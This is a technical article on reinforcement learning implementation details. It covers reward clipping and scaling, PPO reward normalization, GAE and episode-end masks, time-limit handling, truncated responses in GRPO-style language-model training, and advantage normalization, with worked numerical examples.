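Clipping Atari rewards to between −1 and 1 goes back to the deep Q-network, which had to learn every game with the same learning rate. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, OpenAI's PPO code keeps only the sign of each reward. This gives the same result as clipping for whole-number scores, but it would turn a reward of 0.01, which clipping would leave unchanged, into 1.

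Clipping rewards can reverse which of two goals gives the higher return. Suppose the policy has time to collect either ten items worth 1 each or one item worth 50. Without clipping, the single item gives the higher return. If each reward is clipped to [-1, 1], the ten items give a total of 10 and the single item gives only 1, so training favors the ten items.

| Choice | Original total | Total after clipping |
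|---|---|---|
| Ten items worth 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One item worth 50 | 50 | 1 |

Clipping reduces the single item's relative value from five times to one tenth. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when every nonzero reward is larger than 1, a policy trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it receives a reward instead of the total reward.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, tested what happens without clipping. They trained a variant of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards plus Pop-Art, a method that rescales what the network has to predict. With raw rewards alone, typical gradient sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could work. Clipping reduced the range to a factor of almost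 10,000, and Pop-Art to about 20.

The policies also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art policy learned to hunt ghosts, which were worth no more than pellets under clipping, and it scored higher than the clipped policy. In Time Pilot, the clipped policy earned more points in the long run by shooting at everything that moved, while the Pop-Art policy went straight for a valuable mothership to reach the next level. Both policies used a discount of 0.99, so rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away had little effect on them. Overall, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was only 0.4% but the mean was 34%, which suggests that large gains on some games pulled up the average.

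Clipping does well on Atari partly because of how the games work. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, is a good strategy in many of them. There is no reason to expect the same strategy to work for a robot or a trading program, where one rare, large loss may matter more than a thousand small gains.

Later Atari programs used methods that keep the raw reward. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the most common one, which Agent57 used. The network learns a compressed version of each action's value, so large values take up less of the network's output range. The compression preserves the order of the values, so an action worth 50 still ranks above one worth 10.

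### PPO's running reward scale

PPO code for robot tasks usually rescales the reward by a number that it estimates during training. Engstrom and colleagues give the procedure, which starts with a running sum $R = 0$. After each reward $r_t$, the code does the following:

1. Update the sum: $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$.
2. Add $R_t$ to the running statistics, which track the mean and standard deviation of all the sums so far.
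3. Divide $r_t$ by that standard deviation and pass the result to the training algorithm.

Most versions then clip the result to between −10 and 10. The ICLR Blog Track post found no clear evidence that clipping helps.

The sum $R_t$ adds up past rewards, discounting older ones, because the return defined earlier depends on future rewards that the code doesn't have yet. The two sums have similar spreads over a long run, so dividing rewards by the spread of $R_t$ gives the value function targets of moderate size. The discount in step 1 should match the one the algorithm uses. If successive rewards are independent, the standard deviation of $R_t$ is about 7 times that of a single reward at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 22 times at $\gamma = 0.999$. Leaving the wrapper's discount at a default that doesn't match can therefore change the reward scale by a factor of about three.

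If the standard deviation stayed constant, dividing by it would scale every reward by the same positive number and would not change the best policy. In practice the standard deviation changes as data comes in, so the same event can produce different rewards at different times. For example, if a policy receives nothing for 999 steps and then 100, the statistics contain 999 zeros and one 100. Their standard deviation is about 3.2, so the scaled reward is 31.6, which the clip cuts to 10. If the policy receives another 100 a thousand steps later, the statistics also contain the slowly decaying sums that followed the first success. These raise the standard deviation to about 15, so the second 100 is scaled to only 6.6.

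### Subtracting the mean

The procedure divides the reward by the standard deviation but never subtracts the mean. A programmer could easily mistake this for a bug and add the subtraction, because the same code does both when it normalizes observations. But subtracting the mean shifts the reward at every step by a constant, which changes the goal when episode lengths vary.

Suppose a walking robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. The mean reward is 1. If the code subtracts this mean from each reward, every step gets 0, and the robot's total reward is the same however soon it falls.

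Subtracting the mean does more harm if some steps earn more than others. Suppose the robot also earns a bonus for speed, and the running mean is 1.5. A slow, careful walk that earned 1.2 per step then earns −0.3. Its return over 1,000 steps changes from 1,200 to −300, while falling after ten such steps gives −3, so the policy does better by falling over immediately. The error can be much larger if the code subtracts the mean of the running sum $R$ instead of the mean reward, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a steady reward of 1 gives sums of up to 100.

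Subtracting a mean from the value function's targets is safer than subtracting it from the reward, because the reward stays the same and the code can undo the change afterward. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the network predicts a normalized target, and the code multiplies the network's output by the standard deviation and adds the mean back before using it.

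Even this has a complication, which Pop-Art addresses. Suppose the network outputs 3 while the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so its prediction is 3. If new data moves the mean to 50 and the deviation to 10, the same output now means $3 \times 10 + 50 = 80$, although nothing about that state has changed. Pop-Art adjusts the last layer's weights $W$ and bias $b$ whenever the mean $\mu$ and deviation $\sigma$ change:

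$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

The output becomes −4.7, and the prediction is still $-4.7 \times 10 + 50 = 3$.

### Mishandled statistics

A running scale is part of the training program's state, so the program has to save it and update it only with data that belongs in it. Engstrom and colleagues tested the procedure only on and off, so we have to infer the effects of mishandling it from the formula.

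If a run stops and resumes without its reward statistics, the code estimates the standard deviation from scratch. Suppose it had settled at 50 and the first estimates after the restart are around 5. The scaled rewards are then ten times as large as before, and the saved value function's predictions are far too small. A finished policy needs the observation statistics to act, because they determine its inputs, but it doesn't need the reward statistics.

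The running discounted sum of rewards should be reset to zero when an episode ends, but the procedure printed by Engstrom and colleagues omits this step. Without the reset, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 100 at the end of one episode still adds about 50 to the sum 69 steps into the next. The statistics are then computed from sums that mix rewards from different episodes.

If test episodes pass through the same reward-scaling code as training episodes, their rewards change the scale used for training, and how often someone evaluates the policy affects what it learns. Evaluation should also report raw rewards, because a policy's returns often become more spread out as well as higher as it improves, so a scaled score can stay flat while the real one doubles.

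One fault listed by Thomas and colleagues is normalizing observations before applying a wrapper that changes the reward. If the wrapper calculates a distance from the observation, for example, it will use rescaled coordinates. They also list both missing reward scaling and unnecessary reward normalization, so adding normalization everywhere is not a solution.

### Reward-scale experiments

Multiplying rewards by a positive constant preserves the best policy, but it can determine whether training finds it. Henderson and colleagues trained DDPG on HalfCheetah and Hopper with rewards multiplied by a range of constants. On HalfCheetah, the algorithm failed to learn with constants below 0.01. Otherwise, the effects differed between the two tasks and depended on whether the network used layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside it. Several earlier papers had used a constant of 0.1,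 but they found that 1 or 10 often worked well. Henderson and colleagues recommend tuning the constant for each task.

The value network is a likely cause. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that with plain gradient descent, doubling the size of the targets doubles the updates to the last layer but quadruples those to the layers below. Adam removes much of this effect by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient. But its steps are then roughly the same size at any reward scale, so a network whose predictions start near zero takes longer to reach a return of 3,000 than a return of 3.

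Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) found in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that multiplying PPO's rewards by a fixed constant worked as well as using a running scale. They trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks for a million steps, with ten runs per setting. Compared with no scaling, the fixed constant more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper.

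Hsu and colleagues suspect that reward scaling helps because it brings rewards closer in size to the value function's initial predictions. Without it, large rewards dominate the early advantage estimates. Scaling changed the distribution of advantages most in the three tasks where it helped most, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Their value function also had a learning rate 15 times lower than the policy's, which may have made large returns especially hard to learn. The low learning rate can't fully explain the benefit, because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the value function's learning rate and still found that reward scaling had a significant effect.

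A fixed constant is better when the approximate size of the returns is known. It has no statistics to save or reset, and the same event always earns the same reward. The running procedure is more useful for an unfamiliar task or for a single program that handles many tasks.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

When the objective contains a second term, rescaling the reward changes the balance between them. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the goal is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence $D$ from the reference model. If the code multiplies the reward by $c$, the objective becomes

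$$c\,\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D = c\left(\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{c}D\right)$$

Dividing all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by 10, but the configuration file still shows the old value of $\beta$.

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives a right answer and a wrong answer 50% probability each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy then gives the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. Rescaling the rewards to 0.1 and 0 lowers that to 73%.

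A running scale makes the balance between reward and penalty drift during training. Dividing the reward by a running standard deviation $s$ before subtracting the penalty gives the penalty an effective weight of $\beta s$, which changes as $s$ does. Subtracting the penalty first and scaling the combined reward keeps the balance fixed, as long as no clipping follows. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, is sensitive to reward scale in the same way.

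GRPO is an exception because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards and keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 therefore changes neither the advantages nor the penalty. Programmers who remove that division to avoid the bias that Liu and colleagues found will need to retune $\beta$ whenever they change the reward scale.

### Missing rewards

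When a grader times out or a file is missing, code often records the missing reward as zero. The effect of that zero depends on the other rewards. It counts as a failure if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, but as a success if correct answers earn 0 and wrong ones −1.

In GRPO, one missing grade can distort the advantages of the whole group. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, but the grader crashes on one and the code records its reward as 0. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The three graded responses get an advantage of +0.58 each, and the ungraded one gets −1.73, so training discourages a correct answer. If the grader had scored all four, every advantage would have been zero.

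The blog post *When Your Reinforcement Signal Lies* describes a small system that learned from grades of coding sessions. Sessions running at the same time wrote their log locations to the same file, so the grading script could open the wrong log. When it did, it found no tool calls and returned a grade of 0.1. A language model was supposed to catch these false low grades, but the account had used up its quota. The judging function handled the resulting error by returning an empty value, without raising an alert. The post is one developer's account and does not measure the effect on learning.

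The safer approach is to mark the reward as missing, leave that response out of both the baseline and the loss, and count how often this happens. Storing "not a number" instead of zero makes the fault obvious, because the value spreads through later calculations.

Rewards that are correctly zero can still harm training if there are many of them. Huang and Ontañón found that policies trained with rare rewards sometimes settled on a narrow set of actions before learning anything useful. They suspected the cause was too many updates on data without rewards. Early in training, the value function wrongly predicts nonzero returns for such data, so the advantages are nonzero and the policy learns from the errors. If the value function correctly predicted zero, the advantages would be zero and the data should have no effect. As a remedy, Huang and Ontañón skipped the update whenever a batch contained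 no reward.

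## Handling episode ends and estimating advantages

PPO code uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE) to turn rewards into advantages. The calculation runs backward through the stored steps, and at each one it has to account for whether the episode continued, ended or hit a time limit. A mistake there credits an action for rewards it didn't influence, or leaves out credit for rewards it did.

### The GAE recursion

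GAE builds on the one-step prediction error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the value function were exact, $\delta_t$ would equal the advantage on average. Since it isn't, the code could instead add up $k$ real rewards before relying on a prediction:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l \delta_{t+l}$$

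The two forms are equal because every intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. Increasing $k$ makes the estimate noisier but less dependent on the value function's errors.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the estimates for all $k$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

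$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The last form lets the code start at the final step and work backward, keeping one running number. Take an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, predicted values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Step | Reward | Value | Next value | $\delta$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
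| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.300 = 0.385 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.385 = 0.466 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages of steps 1 to 3 would be the one-step errors, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, they would be the actual return minus the predicted value, or 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues point out that $\lambda < 1$ biases the estimate only if the value function is inaccurate, while $\gamma < 1$ biases it even if the value function is perfect. They found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

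### Leaks between episodes

The next value at step 3 is 0 because nothing follows the end of an episode. The code has to enforce this, because its arrays usually do contain something there. As the ICLR Blog Track post explains, PPO programs run several environments in parallel and reset each one as soon as its episode ends. The observation stored after the last step is then the first observation of a new episode. A mask $d_t$, equal to 1 if step $t$ ended the episode and 0 otherwise, keeps the two apart:

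$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma(1-d_t)V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda(1-d_t)\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

Suppose the next episode's first value is 0.5 and its first advantage is 0.466. The table gives the advantages for the original three steps under different mistakes.

| Mask | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.466 | 0.385 | 0.300 |
| Missing from the value term | 0.917 | 0.860 | 0.800 |
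| Missing from both terms | 1.316 | 1.280 | 1.242 |
| Applied one step late | 0.488 | 0.409 | 0.325 |

A leak can also make a negative advantage positive. If the final reward is 0 instead of 1, the correct advantages are −0.437, −0.565 and −0.700. With 0.5 leaking into the value term, they become +0.015, −0.090 and −0.200, so training slightly encourages the first action of a failed episode.

The leak also affects the value function, whose training target is usually the advantage plus the old prediction. At step 3, it raises the target from 1 to 1.5. The higher predictions then leak into the next batch and raise the targets again. This growth continues indefinitely without discounting, but with discounting the predictions settle at the value of playing one episode after another forever. A robot then loses little by falling, because its estimated return includes the rewards from the fresh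 start that follows.

The late mask in the last row is an easy mistake. In the PPO code that the ICLR Blog Track post describes, the flag stored with each observation marks whether it starts a new episode, so the mask for step $t$ should use the flag at position $t+1$. If the code uses position $t$, it treats the first step of the next episode as a final step and gives it an advantage of $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, however well that episode goes. This wrong value almost cancels the leak into step 3, which gets 0.325 instead of 0.300. A programmer who checked only the end of the first episode would probably miss the bug, so a test needs at least two episodes in a row.

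Both incorrect termination flags and missing checks for them appear in the fault survey by Thomas and colleagues.

### Time limits

Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the policy sees varied situations. A robot that is still walking at step 1,000 hasn't failed, and it would have gone on earning rewards. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the code should then add the predicted value of the last state:

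$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode truly ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and never falls. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted return is 100. If the code treats the time limit as a true end, the last step's error is $1 + 0 - 100 = -99$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this error gives the action ten steps earlier an advantage of about −54. Adding the discounted predicted value of the next state makes the last step's error $1 + 99 - 100 = 0$.

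If the time limit is instead part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes, reaching it is a true end and the next value is 0. The observation needs to include the time left. Otherwise the same observation leads to different returns, and the value function learns an average that is wrong for most of them.

Pardo and colleagues tested both cases with the PPO code from OpenAI Baselines and ten random seeds. For tasks without a natural limit, they trained Hopper and Walker2d policies in 300-step episodes and evaluated them for up to a million steps. Adding the predicted value at the time limit clearly beat standard PPO on both robots. They also report that a Hopper policy trained in episodes of only 200 steps could keep hopping for a million steps, about two hours. The gap was larger on a task in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, with 50-step training episodes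 and 1,000-step tests. Some of this advantage comes from the test setup, since standard PPO was optimizing for short episodes but was tested on long ones. The same mismatch occurs when someone adds a time limit to training only for convenience.

Giving the policy the remaining time as an extra input improved results on several of 19 simulated control tasks with time limits. The improvement was clearest with $\gamma = 1$, where PPO without the input often diverged. In the Hopper task, the policy learned to throw the robot forward just before the limit to gain distance. That is a failure if the robot is meant to keep moving, so the programmer has to decide whether the limit is part of the task before choosing how to handle it in code.

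Mishandling timeouts does less harm when episodes rarely reach the time limit or the discount factor is low. It can do more harm in algorithms that reuse stored experience, because how often timeouts occur changes as the policy improves. Pardo and colleagues found that, in a small maze, a larger store of past experience made learning much worse, and that adding the predicted value at timeouts removed nearly all of this effect.

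### Separate flags in Gym

For years, Gym, the library that supplied most of these environments, returned a single flag called `done`. The pole-balancing task CartPole set it after 500 steps even if the pole was still upright. Gym noted the time limit in a separate dictionary of extra information, which training code could easily ignore. OpenAI's reference PPO code adds no predicted value at a time limit. The ICLR Blog Track post describes this as wrong but copies it to reproduce the original results.

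Version 0.26 of Gym, released in 2022, replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, has both. A programmer who updates old code by writing `done = terminated or truncated` and using `done` everywhere brings the old problem back. The two terms of the GAE formula need different masks:

| After step $t$ | Next value in $\delta_t$ | Add $\gamma\lambda\hat{A}_{t+1}$? |
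|---|---|---|
| The episode continues | $V(s_{t+1})$ | Yes |
| The episode truly ends | 0 | No |
| A time limit stops the episode | $V$ of the last state before the reset | No |
| The batch ends in mid-episode | $V(s_{t+1})$ | No, nothing is stored |

When a time limit ends an episode, the next observation in the array may belong to the new episode. If so, the code has to fetch the old episode's last observation from wherever the environment saved it. Otherwise it adds the predicted value of the wrong state.

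### Shaping rewards at the last step

Potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each reward, is safe only if the potential is zero when the episode truly ends. Suppose a robot has to cross a field, and $\Phi$ rises from 0 at the start to 10 at the far side. A pit near the far side ends the episode at a potential of 9, while an exit near the start ends it at a potential of 0 and gives a real reward of 1. Without discounting, the pit gives a total of 9 and the exit gives 1, so the policy learns to enter the pit. If the code sets the final potential to zero, the last shaping reward cancels the earlier ones, so the pit gives a total of 0 and the exit still gives 1.

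At a time limit, by contrast, the code needs to keep the final state's potential. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so the predicted value that the code adds at the limit is $V(s_T) - \Phi(s_T)$. Once this value is discounted, its $-\gamma\Phi(s_T)$ term cancels the $+\gamma\Phi(s_T)$ in the last shaping reward. Setting the potential to zero in that reward would leave the $-\gamma\Phi(s_T)$ uncancelled.

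GAE follows the same rule. Schulman and colleagues show that $\delta_t$ is the shaped reward when the value function is used as the potential. Masking the next value at a true episode end is the same as setting the final potential to zero.

### The missing discount

In theory, discounting enters the policy gradient twice. If the goal is the discounted return from the start of the episode, the gradient is

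$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the policy's probability of the action at step $t$. The advantage $A_t$ already discounts the rewards after that step. The outer factor $\gamma^t$ also gives later actions less weight, because their rewards are discounted more when measured from the start of the episode. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in the Stable Baselines library. All eight implementations left out the outer factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned it. Two of the papers gave an incorrect formula for the gradient.

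Nota and Thomas proved that without this factor the update need not be the gradient of any objective. In their example, the policy goes on from a first state with probability $p$, which depends on $\theta_1$, and then earns 1 with probability $q$, which depends on $\theta_2$. The expected return is $pq$, or $\gamma pq$ with discounting. Writing $p'$ and $q'$ for the derivatives, the usual update is

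$$(\gamma p' q,\ \ p q')$$

The first part comes from the discounted objective and the second from the undiscounted one. Differentiating any smooth function by $\theta_1$ and then $\theta_2$ gives the same result as the reverse order. Here the two orders give $\gamma p'q'$ and $p'q'$, so no function has this gradient unless $\gamma = 1$.

In a second example, the policy has one parameter, so it chooses action A with the same probability in every state, and $\gamma = 0$. At step 1, A earns 1 and B earns −1. At step 2, A earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while B earns 2 but leads to −100. Always choosing A gives the highest first reward and the highest total. But the update uses only immediate rewards and weights both steps equally, so the larger reward difference at step 2 drives the policy to always choose B, for a total of −99, the worst possible result. With the outer factor, step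 2 would have no weight and the policy would learn to choose A.

These cases are extreme, though Nota and Thomas say similar ones exist for $\gamma = 0.99$ if episodes are long enough. In an October 2026 revision, they specify that the theorem covers the plain update computed from the current policy's own episodes and doesn't establish what PPO's full procedure does. They also acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear.

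Adding the factor would usually be a mistake. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would give step 500 a weight of about 0.7%, so a robot learning to walk would learn almost nothing from later steps. Most people want a good undiscounted return and use $\gamma$ to reduce noise, as the GAE paper does. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) also treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient. It is best to document the omission and leave the code unchanged. The factor makes no difference in language-model training with $\gamma = 1$, because both factors are then 1.

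### Finding the end of a response

A language model's episode truly ends when the model generates an end-of-sequence token. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the last slot in the array is often padding rather than the end of the response.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, describes how to read a response's score from the reward model. The model produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end-of-sequence token is the score. In one example from the paper, the number is 0.65 at that token, 0.24 one token earlier and −4.63 four tokens earlier. To locate the end-of-sequence token, the paper's code finds the first padding token and steps back by one.

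Many programs also use the end-of-sequence token as the padding token. Huang and colleagues advise against this, because code that masks padding out of the loss then masks the real ending too. During supervised fine-tuning, the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing. Code that finds the score by stepping back one token from the first padding token also fails, because it mistakes the real end-of-sequence token for padding and reads 0.24 instead of 0.65. In reinforcement learning, the same mask would remove the decision to stop from the policy's loss, so the model would get no direct credit for stopping at the right place.

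PPO code has to place the score on the last generated token. Suppose the three-step example is a correct response followed by padding, and the code puts the reward of 1 in the last slot of the array. If the end-of-episode mask is correct, the reward never reaches the response, and the advantages are −0.437, −0.565 and −0.700, the same as for a wrong answer. If the mask is also missing, the reward propagates back through the padding and is multiplied by 0.95 at each slot, so less than 1% is left after 100 slots. GRPO avoids this bug because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

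GRPO still needs a mask to keep padding out of the loss. If a response has 100 real tokens and 900 padding tokens, an unmasked loss contains nine padding terms for every real one. For a correct response, those terms train the model to produce padding. Padding can also distort the averages used to normalize advantages and to weight responses by length.

In a conversation with several turns, the episode continues through the gaps between turns. The text in a gap may come from a user or a tool, and the policy shouldn't train on it, but the reward at the end of the conversation should still reach the earlier turns. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes code that skips these tokens and carries the running advantage and next value across them unchanged. Resetting both to zero would make each turn look like a failed episode.

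### Responses that hit the length limit

A response can also stop because it reached the maximum length. This resembles a time limit, but the remedy from robot control is hard to apply because GRPO has no value function to predict how the response would have ended, and a grader usually can't judge a missing answer. Programmers therefore either penalize the response or leave it out of the loss.

RLHF code has traditionally penalized unfinished responses. Lambert explains that a reward model scores unfinished text unpredictably, so the code should score only responses with an end-of-sequence token and give the rest a fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues used −1, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used −10. The right penalty depends on the reward model, because if finished responses typically score −3, a penalty of −1 rewards the policy for never finishing.

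For long chains of thought, penalizing truncated responses can punish sound reasoning that ran past the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tested masking these responses out of the loss instead, using a 32-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. Its GRPO baseline, which gave truncated responses a negative reward, scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems. Masking raised the score to 36%. The gain equals about two problems, and there is only one score per configuration, so we can't tell how much of the gain a second training run would reproduce.

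*DAPO* also introduced a gradual length penalty. Adding it after another change to the algorithm raised the score from 38% to 41%. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 before the penalty, so one that takes 18,432 tokens still gets 0.5.

Masking is itself ambiguous in GRPO, because the truncated responses can still affect the group's mean and standard deviation. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared three versions. Suppose a group has one correct response, one wrong response and two truncated ones, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0:

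| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 each |
| Mask before computing the group's statistics | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Mask afterward | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Masking advantages after computing them means they no longer sum to zero. Neither kind of mask improved results when the trained models were allowed longer answers, and the final Skywork recipe used no mask.

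Masking also changes the policy's incentives. On a hard problem, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage and an endless one gets zero, so training shifts probability toward responses that never finish. By contrast, leaving out a response is safe when the grader crashes at random, because the policy has no influence over the crash. *VL Norm* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle and found that, as expected, masking produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest. Neither improved accuracy.

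The length limit probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking helped in a first training stage with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000, training without the mask gave better results and shorter responses. A tight limit cuts off many responses that were on the way to a correct answer. A response that reaches a generous limit is more likely to be making no progress, so penalizing it is appropriate. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, also found that masking helps with short and medium-length reasoning but does little for long reasoning.

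A selective mask is meant to separate the two kinds of truncated response. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, masked a truncated response only if it had not given a wrong answer and its last 128 tokens did not repeat the 128 before them. It masked only a set proportion of the responses that met both conditions. Masking every truncated response led to a fast early peak and then a sharp decline, while selective masking was more stable and ended higher.

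Penalizing responses that hit the length limit also teaches a model to be brief, even when that isn't intended. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit a 3,072-token limit at the start of training, and the share fell as the policy adapted. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the effect deliberately by giving a reward of 1 only to answers that are correct and under a chosen length. If brevity isn't the goal, a falling truncation rate alone is a poor sign of progress, because the policy may have stopped attempting solutions that need more tokens.

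## Normalizing advantages

Most reinforcement learning code normalizes the advantages before computing the loss. It subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, such as $10^{-6}$, prevents division by zero. The normalized advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, whatever units the reward uses. Subtracting the mean determines which actions training encourages, and dividing by the standard deviation determines how strongly. Both effects depend on whether the code calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over the whole batch, a minibatch or the responses to one prompt.

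### Batches, minibatches and groups

Suppose a batch contains eight responses to each of two prompts, one hard and one medium. One response to the hard prompt is correct, and four responses to the medium prompt are correct. Correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The table gives the advantages of a correct and a wrong response under four methods.

| Method | Hard prompt | Medium prompt |
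|---|---|---|
| Group mean, no division | +0.875, −0.125 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| Group mean and deviation (GRPO) | +2.65, −0.38 | +1, −1 |
| Batch mean and deviation | +1.48, −0.67 | +1.48, −0.67 |
| Group mean, batch deviation | +1.89, −0.27 | +1.08, −1.08 |

In the GRPO row, the hard prompt has a mean reward of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331, so the correct response gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65.

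With a batch mean, a correct response gets the same advantage on every prompt. If the policy always solves a prompt, all eight responses to it get +1.48, even though none was better than the others. These updates cancel out on average, for the same reason that any baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but they add noise.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales every advantage by the same factor, so the last row has the same proportions as the first. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that normalizing over a batch therefore preserves the best policy. Dividing by each group's standard deviation scales the advantages for each prompt by a different factor. *Part I* recommends the method in the last row, which beat GRPO and DAPO on mathematics problems when combined with a change to how the loss averages over tokens.

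PPO programs often split a batch into minibatches and normalize advantages within each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the mean and standard deviation of a small minibatch are noisy. Suppose four actions have advantages of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Normalizing them together gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the first two fall in one minibatch and the last two in another, the results are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training then discourages the second action, which did better than the baseline, and encourages the third, which did worse. Larger minibatches make such sign changes rarer, and normalizing before the split avoids them.

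### How the group deviation reweights prompts

When nearly all responses to a question are right or nearly all are wrong, $\sigma$ is small, so dividing by it gives the question more weight. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both this division and the division by response length.

In the example, the division triples the advantages on the hard prompt but only doubles them on the medium one. The average size of the advantages is still smaller on the hard prompt, 0.66 compared with 1, because the one correct response gets a large advantage but the seven wrong ones get small ones. Verma therefore goes too far in describing GRPO as nearly ignoring prompts with an even split.

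Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact effect for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, and let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong ones. Without the division, the prompt's update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G}\,\bar{s}_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) = \sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

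With the division, the factor is $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. The division raises the factor from 0.109 to 0.331 for the hard prompt and from 0.25 to 0.5 for the medium prompt. The hard prompt's weight therefore rises from 44% to 66% of the medium prompt's.

The division also changes the goal of training. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, training maximizes the average of $p$. With it, and with large groups, training maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is

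$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

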